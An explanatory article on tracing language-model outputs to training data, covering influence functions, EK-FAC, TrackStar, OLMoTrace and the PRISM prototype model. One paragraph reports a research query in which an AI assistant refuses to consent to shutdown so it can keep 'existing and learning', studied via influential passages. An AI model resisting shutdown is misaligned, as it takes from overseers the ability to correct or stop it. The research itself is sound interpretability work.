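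The product $h_i \cdot h$ measures how similar the new hidden state is to example $i$'s, and $\alpha_i$ contains the example's weight toward each class.

In a language model, every position in the training text is an example and every token is a class. With the usual loss, the weight of a position toward a token is proportional to $1 - p$ if that token came next and to $-p$ if another one did, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token there. Suppose the model is continuing "The capital of Germany is". A similar training position where "Berlin" came next and the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.6 raises the logit of "Berlin", with a weight proportional to 0.4. A similar position where "Bonn" came next and the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.3 lowers that logit, with a weight proportional to −0.3.

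The negative terms can be as informative as the positive ones. Yeh and colleagues examined an image classifier that had mistaken an antelope for a deer. The training pictures that counted most strongly against "antelope" showed antelopes together with other animals but were labeled as the other animal. A user who saw only the positive examples would have missed this flaw in the data.

Few networks meet the conditions exactly, but Yeh and colleagues refitted the output layer of a trained image classifier in less than a minute so that the classifier met them. The sum then had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's outputs.

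For a large language model, however, the sum has trillions of terms for every token the model writes. Many are tiny and many cancel out, so the ten largest may account for very little of the logit. The formula also treats the hidden states as fixed, although the backbone that produces them learned from the same text. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls this dependence on the final layer the method's main disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can account for the whole model.

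The sum can also understate the role of training positions where the model learned a fact it now predicts well. If the model now gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.999 at some training position, that position has a weight close to zero, even if the model learned the fact there. The sum describes how the finished output layer balances its remaining errors, not where the model learned each fact.

### The influence score

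Influence functions estimate a training example's influence without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The calculation uses gradients and a Hessian. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that show how the loss changes when each parameter rises slightly. The Hessian is a square matrix of curvatures that show how each slope changes when any parameter changes slightly.

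Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimize the average training loss $J$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of $J$ at that point. Now give training example $m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum, the total slope must again be zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L_m(\theta) = 0$$

The slope of $J$ is zero at $\theta^*$ and changes at the rate given by the Hessian, so nearby it is approximately $H(\theta - \theta^*)$. The parameters therefore move by

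$$\theta - \theta^* \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L_m$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a query, such as a particular answer to a particular question, shows that the query's loss falls by $\epsilon$ times

$$I(m, q) = \nabla L_q^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_m$$

A training example's influence score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. A positive score means that giving the example more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

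For example, a model might have a single parameter, $\theta$, and predict that number for everything. Its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Training on 1, 2 and 6 sets $\theta$ to their average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient is 3 − 5 = −2 for the query 5 and 3 − 6 = −3 for the training example 6. The influence of 6 on the query is therefore (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6.

Removing an example from a set of three corresponds to $\epsilon = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the formula predicts that the parameter would move from 3 to 2 and the query's loss would rise by 2. But a model trained on 1 and 2 would have a parameter of 1.5, and the loss would rise by about 4.1. The formula is inaccurate here because removing one example in three is a large change. With a hundred copies of each number, it predicts that removing a single 6 would move the parameter to 2.99, which is almost exactly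 right.

When a model has several parameters, the Hessian can change which training example ranks as most influential. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1), example A has the gradient (2, 0), and example B has the gradient (0, 1). The dot product with the query gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. But if the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the rest of the training data limits how far one example can move the first parameter. Dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1, so B is more influential.

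### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to calculate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest models to which influence functions had been applied were image models with 300 million parameters.

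EK-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature. It treats the layers as independent, so each has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient of each weight is the product of the input to that weight and the slope of the loss at its output. EK-FAC assumes these two factors vary independently, so it can average them separately and combine the results.

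This saves a lot of space. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix would have a trillion entries. The two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output slopes, are each 1,000 by 1,000 and have two million entries in total. Inverting them also gives the inverse of the large matrix. The independence assumption distorts the curvatures, so EK-FAC keeps the directions defined by the small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each of the million directions from actual gradients. Finally, Grosse and colleagues added a constant to all the curvatures so that nearly flat directions would not produce enormous scores.

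The remaining difficulty is calculating the training gradients. Doing this for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model, so repeating it for each query would be impractical. Grosse and colleagues tried choosing 10,000 candidate passages by keyword, but this misses influential passages that share few words with the query. They also compressed the query gradients and kept many in memory, so that they could calculate each training gradient once and compare it with all of them. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens this way, still only a fraction of the training data.

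### Influence in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues compared a model of 810 million parameters with one of 52 billion. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it wanted to "continue existing and learning". For the smaller model, the most influential training passages shared short strings of words with this answer. In one of them, the writer said that an Israeli government had no right to continue existing. For the larger model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

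For a word problem about a girl selling hair clips, the most influential passage shown for the small model came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold an elevator. For the large model, the most influential passages contained solutions to mathematical problems. English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of two queries in the small model, but their influence grew with model size. For simple factual queries, even the small model's influential passages often contained the answer.

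A user could learn something from these lists, but each passage has little effect on the answer. Grosse and colleagues give a passage a score of 1 if it adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries whose score distributions they plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. If the effects add up, it would take about 138 passages scoring 0.1 each to raise an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query.

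Influence also depends on word order. A passage had a significant effect only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. By that pattern, "The first President of the United States was George Washington" would influence a model's answer to a question about the first president, but "George Washington was the first President of the United States" would have almost no effect. Both sentences support the answer equally well, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that only one influenced it.

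Some highly ranked passages looked irrelevant, and nearly all their influence came from a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues marked these as spurious and usually showed the next passage instead, but they could not tell whether the cause was an error in the method or a real effect. They calculated influence only for models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so the science-fiction passage can help explain how a plea to continue existing became a possible answer, but not why the assistant gave that answer instead of another.

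### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues searched an 8-billion-parameter model's training data and showed that influence and support differ. They made such searches practical by storing compressed gradients. Their method, TrackStar, first calculates the gradient of each passage and divides every entry by its typical size for that parameter. It then uses a random projection to compress the billions of entries to 65,536 numbers. It uses an approximate Hessian to reduce the components that all queries of the same form share, and finally scales every gradient to the same length. The influence score is the dot product of two such vectors.

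Without scaling, the top results were often long, irrelevant texts, because long passages tend to have large gradients whatever their topic. The compressed gradients for all 365 million passages in the training data take up 87 terabytes, but once they are stored, a new query doesn't require computing any more training gradients.

For 5,415 factual queries, Chang and colleagues checked whether the retrieved passages stated the fact, and measured how much the probability of the answer rose when they gave the finished model one more training step on each passage. The table compares TrackStar with BM25, the standard keyword search, and Gecko, which compares passages by their meaning. The rank score is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so a query scores 0.25 if that passage is in fourth place.

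| Method | Queries with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Rank score | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90. Even a perfect list of supporting sentences would therefore have had less effect on the model than TrackStar's selections, so poor search results don't fully explain the difference.

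The influential passages give some idea of why. For the statement that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model seems to have associated the name with Ethiopia. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top passage listed a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is in English, a highly ranked passage was a web page that repeated the word "English" over and over. Some passages were noise, such as a podcast description for a question about Cadillac.

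If a user sees that the best match for the statement about Shumye shares only his first name, they can suspect that the model was guessing. For 28.5 percent of the 1,592 queries that the model answered incorrectly, a passage did state the model's answer. Many of these answers turned out to be acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais.

The extra training step is a limited test of influence because it measures how the finished model would change if it were trained on a passage again. If the model can already supply a fact, training on a plain statement of that fact changes it little. Chang and colleagues suggest that this explains why fewer of the influential passages stated the most common facts. The test also favors TrackStar over a keyword search, because a training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar's own calculation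 uses that gradient too.

Other models show a similar gap. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

### Finding verbatim matches

Searching the training data for wording identical to the output needs no gradients and is fast enough to use during a conversation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

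OLMoTrace is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the order is "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat", "the mat". To look up "the mat was red", the program finds where the phrase would go in the list, right after "the mat". The longest match is always with one of the entries next to that place, so one search is enough to find it. OLMoTrace runs these searches in parallel for every starting point in the answer.

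It then drops matches that are part of a longer one and ranks the rest by the product of their tokens' frequencies, lowest first, which favors long phrases with rare words. The system keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer and retrieves up to ten documents for each, choosing at random if there are more. It then uses BM25 to order the documents by their similarity to the whole conversation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the first document averaged 1.82.

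In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open a web page containing the same words and judge whether to trust that page. In another, a line from the model's Tolkien-style story also appears in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. Users can also see that an apparently original calculation appears word for word in the training data.

Liu and colleagues warn that these matches do not establish a cause and are not meant as evidence for the answer. If ten thousand web pages contain the same phrase about the Space Needle, the model would almost certainly have learned it without the ten on display. It could also have learned the fact from differently worded pages and produced a common phrase by combining familiar words. Showing influence would still require retraining the model without the matching documents. The lack of a match does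 not rule out influence, since the passage about Hal shared few words with the answer it influenced.

Small changes in wording are enough to hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so longer code breaks into short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens its rank score was about 30 to 45 points lower.

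Matches also tend to appear in the less decisive parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies the same search to moral judgments by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the matched tokens, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. This is partly because a decision is only a few words long. Still, a user who wants to know why the model reached its decision would find almost no matches for the decision itself.

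Every method that searches the training data needs access to it. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that major developers keep the origins of their data secret. Those developers could offer a service like OLMoTrace, but outsiders could not check whether it covered all the training data.

### Whether the scores match retraining

Influence scores are supposed to predict how a model would change if someone retrained it without a given training example. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, but large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) traces most of the error in influence scores to these violated assumptions.

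They argue that the scores instead approximate the effect of adjusting the finished model to reduce the loss on one example, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving far from its current parameters. Influence scores predict the result of this adjustment fairly well, so Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against it instead of against retraining. EK-FAC was as accurate as an older, much slower method and more accurate than multiplying the gradients without a Hessian.

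This defense makes the scores meaningful, but it changes what they explain. A publisher might ask whether a chatbot would have written a paragraph without a certain book. That question concerns a training run that never included the book, whereas the adjustment starts from a model already trained on it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment probably misses large reorganizations inside a model during training, and they leave open how well it captures the effects people care about.

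Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they tested influence functions on several tasks and got poor results in most settings. They attribute these to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behavior.

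Retraining is itself an unreliable standard because two runs on the same data give different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. Suppose removing a document lowers an answer's log probability by 0.01 on average, while runs on the same data typically vary by 0.1. A researcher would need hundreds of runs with the document and hundreds without it to detect the effect. Ley and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to build prototypes into the model and estimate influence through them.

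One solution is to consider a single training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other source of chance, so that the same data always produces the same model. Each training example has a weight, normally 1, and the loss on a query is then a function of these weights. MAGIC works backwards through every step of training to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. To predict the effect of removing several examples, it adds up their individual effects.

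*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect predictions of how a model's loss changes when examples are left out of its training data. Researchers usually test such predictions with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random set of examples each time, and check whether the predicted changes in loss are in the same order as the actual ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random predictions score about 0.

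With MAGIC, attribution can predict the effect of retraining, at least for one run and for random sets of removed examples. But random sets leave an important case untested. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing all of them could erase it from the model, even if each has little influence alone. Adding up their individual effects would still predict almost no change, and a random set would hardly ever contain all fifty documents to reveal the error.

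Explaining one answer with this method also takes about as much computation as training the model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applies the underlying calculation to models with up to 2 billion parameters, but for tasks such as choosing training data, where one calculation serves the whole model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the computation by combining queries. One pass through training can measure the influences for any weighted mixture of queries, so a few well-chosen mixtures can approximate the influences for a larger number of queries. On a language model with 92 million parameters, trained on children's stories, their two methods did better than the alternatives feasible with the same amount of computation.

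### Controlled tests in 2026

Small models allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove all the relevant training text and train again. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. To study reflexive pronouns, for example, they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences containing them. They looked for test items where the full model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself" and the other model did not. Then they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

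They did this for four grammatical patterns and for facts such as a country's capital, using TrackStar, K-FAC (EK-FAC without the final correction of the curvatures) and simple gradient similarity. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The kind of relevance also varied with the phenomenon, model size and method. These results are more encouraging than a general finding that influence functions fail, but a user would still have to work out how a particular passage was relevant.

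Influence scores can correctly identify some training sentences that do not contain a grammatical pattern but help a model learn it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a parallel study by Dai and colleagues, who removed from the training data the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern being studied. For 15 patterns, this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

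*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reverses the calculation. Its method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of the finished model on the model's own output to make that output more likely, and trains another copy to make it less likely. It then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. This avoids calculating a gradient for every training passage, but DABGO must still run both copies on every passage for each output.

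DABGO's developers tested it by giving the model one training step on the selected passages and measuring how much the output's probability changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia text, BM25's top passage changed the probability by 159 percent and DABGO's by 134 percent, but DABGO scored higher with larger sets of passages. TrackStar scored only 3.9 percent, but the developers ran it without its correction for components that similar queries share. The measure also ignores whether the probability rises or falls, so a passage that makes the output less likely can score high.

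Such tests can be noisy. In a model trained on literary texts, one random passage changed the probability by 43 percent. The developers therefore also retrained this model without the selected passages. Removing the passages chosen by DABGO raised the loss more than removing those chosen by the other methods. Retraining provides the right kind of evidence, but this result comes from four generated texts and a training set of only 2 million tokens.

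Storing gradients during training avoids a separate pass over the data. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) does this while fine-tuning models through small added matrices. Traceprop lengthened training by 2.6 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.7 and 27.0 percent for the best competing tool. On a tiny model, where hundreds of retraining runs were feasible, both tools had linear datamodeling scores of about 0.64.

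The failures in the same paper matter more for explanation. On a 160-million-parameter model that classified the sentiment of sentences, Nautiyal could not tell the methods apart because the retraining results were too noisy. Another test was to find training examples with wrong labels or a deliberately planted trigger. Attribution did no better at this than ranking examples by gradient size or by similarity to the query, which are both much simpler methods.

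In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) test whether a search can find the source of an answer when similar wording is misleading. They used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, and continued training nine models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles. They then asked the models questions about the articles. Each article also had decoys, which kept the topic and much of the wording but left out or altered the facts needed for the answers.

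The best of eleven text-search methods placed a correct source among its top ten results 37.3 percent of the time, averaged over plain questions and several kinds of disguised ones. A ranking model trained on examples to reject the decoys reached 52.2 percent, so a user who read all ten documents would still not find the source for almost half the answers. The benchmark counts a document as correct if it contains the facts, and the researchers did not retrain any model without it. A successful search therefore shows where a user can check the answer, but the model may have learned the answer from one of the paraphrases.

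## PRISM: predicting each token from learned prototypes

PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling) is a language model that computes each token's logit from a few learned prototypes and a remainder, so a user can see which prototypes contributed without searching for causes afterwards. Ley and Adebayo first described it in December 2025. Ley and colleagues gave a fuller account in July 2026, which includes a better version of the largest model.

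### From hidden state to logits

PRISM keeps the ordinary backbone and output matrix and adds a step between them. The backbone produces the hidden state $h$, and PRISM compares it with each of its prototypes $p_i$, which are vectors of the same length. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$c_i = \frac{h \cdot p_i}{\|h\|\,\|p_i\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. PRISM sets negative similarities to zero, keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the others to zero as well. The results are the activations $a_i$. (PRISM can also multiply the similarities by a learned constant.)

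Next, PRISM multiplies each active prototype by its activation and adds up the results. The sum approximates the hidden state, and the residual $r$ is whatever the approximation misses:

$$r = h - \sum_i a_i\, p_i$$

PRISM then adds the residual back, so the output layer receives exactly the original hidden state. Ley and Adebayo kept the residual so that PRISM would not have to force rare tokens through the prototypes. Since the output layer only multiplies by the matrix $W$, the logits split into separate parts:

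$$\ell = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

The vector $W p_i$, which Ley and colleagues call the prototype's vocabulary signature, stays fixed after training. For each token in the vocabulary, it gives the amount by which the prototype raises or lowers that token's logit when the prototype's activation is 1.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and PRISM kept only the two most similar prototypes. The hidden state is (4, 3), and the prototypes are A = (4, 0), B = (0, 5) and C = (−2, 0). Their similarities to the hidden state are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8, so PRISM drops C. The weighted sum of A and B is 0.8 × (4, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 5) = (3.2, 3), which leaves a residual of (0.8, 0). If the row of $W$ for the token "help" is (1, 0.5), then A adds 3.2 to its logit, B adds 1.5 and the residual adds 0.8, for a total of 5.5.

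Activations are never negative because Ley and Adebayo wanted explanations of the form "this looks like that" and not "this doesn't look like that". But a signature can contain negative numbers. If the row for "glue" is (1, −0.5), prototype B lowers the logit for "glue" by 1.5. A user who sees only the tokens that a prototype favors will miss the ones it makes less likely.

This design also avoids storing the huge matrix that a ProtoPNet-style output layer would need, with one number for every pair of prototype and token. Multiplying $W$ by the prototypes gives the same kind of matrix, and the model already has $W$, so PRISM only has to store the prototypes.

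The saving comes with a restriction, since PRISM can't set each number in the table separately. Two tokens with similar rows in $W$ get similar support from every prototype. A standard language model's output layer has the same restriction.

### An unfinished sentence

The story about Timmy and the broken thing that "can be fixed with a little" shows how this works. Ley and colleagues used a small PRISM model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model had 16 active prototypes at this position, and the researchers examined four of them.

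"Bit" completes the set phrase "a little bit" and depends mainly on prototype 605, which strongly raises its logit. Prototype 76 supports words for practical action, such as "help", "work" and "fix". Prototype 884 supports "love", "care", "kindness", "effort" and "creativity", and prototype 497 gives weaker support to "help", "love" and "patience". "Help" therefore gets most of its support from the prototypes for practical action and for kindness between people.

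For each prototype, the user can also read training contexts in which it was highly active. The contexts for prototype 884 involve care and love, effort, and creativity. Finding such contexts takes one pass over the training text, though Ley and Adebayo report that the matches stop improving after about 1 percent of it.

A list of probabilities would show that "bit" and "love" are both plausible next words. This explanation also shows that "bit" is plausible because of a common phrase, and "love" because of stories in which kindness solves a problem. It still shows only part of the calculation, because the display combines the other twelve prototypes into a single column.

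### The four losses

PRISM's backbone, output layer and prototypes all train together. The training loss has four parts. One is the usual penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Another is the squared length of the residual, which pushes the prototypes to account for as much of the hidden state as possible. The other two are clustering losses:

$$L_{R_1} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_t\, c_{t,i}, \qquad L_{R_2} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_i\, c_{t,i}$$

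Here $K$ is the number of prototypes, $n$ is the number of token positions in the current batch of text, and $c_{t,i}$ is the similarity between position $t$ and prototype $i$. Lowering $L_{R_1}$ moves every prototype toward at least one position, and lowering $L_{R_2}$ moves every position toward at least one prototype. Li, Liu and colleagues used the same pair of ideas for handwritten digits. Neither loss needs class labels, whereas ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses do.

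Without the clustering losses, PRISM would be a sparse dictionary, a set of vectors that can be combined a few at a time to rebuild many others. A dictionary's entries may not resemble anything in the data. Suppose the training text produces the hidden states (4, 3) and (3, 4). The entries (5, 0) and (0, 5) rebuild both perfectly, since 0.8 × (5, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 5) = (4, 3), and swapping the weights gives (3, 4). But each entry is about 37 degrees away from the nearest real hidden state, so no training example illustrates it well. The clustering losses would turn the entries toward the two real states.

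PRISM has no projection step, so some distance remains between each prototype and the contexts a user reads. Koulogeorge and colleagues would count this as a failure of faithfulness. Their standard seems too strict for a prototype meant to represent a group of contexts with different next words, but the size of the distance still matters.

Ley and Adebayo also describe an optional loss that spreads the prototypes apart so they overlap less. Ley and colleagues did not use it in their larger runs on web text.

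### Experiments on children's stories

To test what each part of the design contributes, Ley and colleagues trained versions of PRISM on TinyStories with a 124-million-parameter backbone. The standard version has 1,024 prototypes, 16 of them active at each position.

The table uses two measures besides the loss. Coverage is each prototype's highest similarity to any real context, averaged over all prototypes, with a maximum of 1. The weighted rank measures how specific the prototypes are. It is the correct token's average rank in the active prototypes' signatures, giving more weight to prototypes that contributed more. A low number means the prototypes responsible for a token also rank it above most other tokens.

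| Version | Loss | Coverage | Rise in loss without the residual | Rise in loss without the prototypes | Weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 0.610 | 7.921 | 61.6 |
| Mild clustering | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 0.610 | 8.085 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 15.4 |
| Strong clustering | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 0.726 | 7.970 | 11.7 |
| Standard, 8 active | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 5.3 |
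| Standard, 64 active | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 43.1 |
| Standard, 4,096 prototypes | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 0.569 | 8.412 | 8.1 |

Standard clustering raised coverage from 0.179 to 0.987, meaning the angle between a typical prototype and the nearest real context fell from about 80 degrees to about 9. The loss rose only from 1.2435 to 1.2513, an increase in perplexity of less than 1 percent. Mild clustering achieved most of the gain in coverage with about a sixth of the increase in loss.

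One test sentence was "she made a big, yummy cake for her best friend's birthday". In the model without clustering, the prototype that contributed most to "cake" favored "tiger", "gorilla", "child", "cat" and "dancer". In the clustered model, the top prototype favored "cake", "pastry", "cakes", "batter" and "dessert". Both models could predict "cake", but a person would recognize only the clustered model's top prototype as relevant.

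Clustering doesn't always have this effect. For the word "dragon" in another story, the top prototype in the standard version favored "story", "bird", "and" and "new". With 8 active prototypes instead of 16, the top one favored "dragon", "knight", "king" and "knights". With 4,096 prototypes instead of 1,024, it favored "prince", "knight", "queen" and "dragon".

Using fewer active prototypes made them more specific but made the model rely more on the residual. With 8 active, the weighted rank was 5.3, and removing the residual raised the loss by 0.951. With 64 active, the weighted rank was 43.1, and removing the residual raised the loss by 0.196. A developer has to choose between a short explanation that leaves out more and a long one made of less specific prototypes.

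The effect of adding prototypes is less clear. The versions with 512 and 4,096 prototypes both had a better weighted rank than the standard one, with the 512 version at 12.1. But the 4,096 version had lower coverage than the standard one, so some of its prototypes were further from any real context. Ley and colleagues give no error ranges for these results, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

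### Fitting prototypes to a finished model

Fitting prototypes to an existing language model would avoid the expense of training one from scratch. Ley and colleagues tried this with a standard model already trained on TinyStories. They replaced the model's output step with PRISM's and kept the backbone fixed, training only the prototypes, the output matrix and, in some versions, a small additional layer before them.

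The fitted prototypes supplied between 60 and 72 percent of the positive support for the correct token, compared with 94 percent in a PRISM model trained from scratch. Coverage never exceeded 0.473, compared with 0.987 in that model. The best of the fitted models predicted slightly better, with a loss of 1.227 against 1.251, but their prototypes were much less like real contexts.

One likely reason is that training from scratch also changes the backbone, so that its hidden states form groups that prototypes can represent. Ley and colleagues tested this by checking whether positions with similar hidden states shared an active prototype. Similarity in the final hidden state predicted sharing with a score of 0.939 in PRISM and 0.597 in the standard model, where 0.5 is chance. At layer 10 of 12, the scores were 0.718 and 0.296. But this comparison favors PRISM, because both models were scored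 against PRISM's own set of active prototypes.

Ley and colleagues ran a fairer check using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a trained model's hidden states from a few components. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on each model and passed the rebuilt hidden states to the output layer. The loss rose by 0.262 for PRISM, 0.332 for the version without clustering and 0.470 for the standard model. PRISM's hidden states are therefore easier to break into a few components, even with a method that does not use its prototypes.

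These experiments do not show how well fitting could work if the whole backbone continued to train. That would still take less compute than training from scratch, and it might recover more of the structure.

Even in a model trained from scratch, most pairs of positions share at least one active prototype. Ley and colleagues found that 26.8 percent of random pairs had none in common, compared with 6.6 percent without clustering. If each position's 16 active prototypes were chosen at random from the 1,024, about 78 percent of pairs would have none in common. Some prototypes must therefore be active far more often than others, and a prototype that responds to many contexts explains less about any one of them.

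### Larger models

Children's stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, so Ley and colleagues also trained PRISM on two collections of web text. One was FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. The other was part of Nemotron-CC, a larger web collection, to which they added code and scientific data. They compared PRISM with standard models that had the same backbone and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The benchmark scores in the table are average accuracies, in percent, on seven tests, mostly of common sense and school science.

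| Training text and model size | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, PRISM | Benchmarks, standard | Benchmarks, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb, 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| FineWeb, 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| FineWeb, 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron, 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7 | 47.3 |

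On FineWeb, PRISM's perplexity is 10 to 14 percent higher than the standard model's at the three smaller sizes and 5 percent higher at 1.6 billion parameters. These results don't show that the gap shrinks as models grow, because the largest PRISM model also used different settings. It had 16,384 prototypes instead of 8,192, with 32 active instead of 256, and half the weight on the clustering losses. Ley and colleagues describe it as a later and stronger run.

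In Ley and Adebayo's earlier run, their model of the same size had a loss of 2.84, compared with 2.72 for the standard model. Its perplexity was about 12 percent higher, a gap similar to that of the smaller models. The later improvement therefore came from changes to the run and not from the model's size. The same changes might help smaller models too, but the comparison doesn't include any with the new settings.

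Ley and Adebayo say PRISM's validation loss is within 5 percent of that of standard models. This is accurate, but it makes the gap sound smaller than it is, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. For their largest model, a 4 percent difference in loss corresponded to a 12 percent difference in perplexity.

PRISM did worse on Nemotron, where it was 2.4 points behind the standard model on the benchmarks after 10 billion tokens. It caught up with five times as much training text, averaging 49.75 percent after 50 billion tokens, compared with the standard model's 49.67 percent after 10 billion. Ley and colleagues did not train the standard model beyond 10 billion tokens, so the gap at 50 billion is unknown.

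The benchmark averages are also somewhat noisy. PRISM's Nemotron average fell from 47.3 to 46.7 percent between 10 and 20 billion tokens before rising again. Most of the noise comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which PRISM's accuracy varied between 53 and 61 percent with no clear trend. Perplexity improved at every step, from 17.90 to 15.26, and is probably the better measure of how fast PRISM was learning.

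The prototypes themselves add little computation. At 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM trained at 97.3 percent of the standard model's speed and used 50.9 gigabytes of memory instead of 49.1. Most of the extra computation would come from the additional training needed to match the standard model's quality. The models tested are small by current standards, and the results don't show how much computation PRISM would add to a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

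Coverage stayed between 0.94 and 0.997 in all these runs, so the prototypes remained close to real contexts even with much more varied text.

### Why an exact sum is not enough

Ley and Adebayo write that in PRISM, "every output logit can be faithfully traced back to these clusters" of training examples. The contributions of the prototypes and the residual always add up exactly to the logit, but this would be true for any prototypes, because PRISM defines the residual as whatever the prototypes leave over.

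If we replace A and B in the earlier example with two arbitrary vectors, (1, 2) and (2, −1), their similarities to the hidden state (4, 3) are about 0.89 and 0.45. They add 1.79 and 0.67 to the logit of "help", the residual adds 3.04, and the total is still 5.5. Similarly, the model without clustering gave an exact breakdown of its logit for "cake", even though its most important prototype favored "tiger" and "gorilla".

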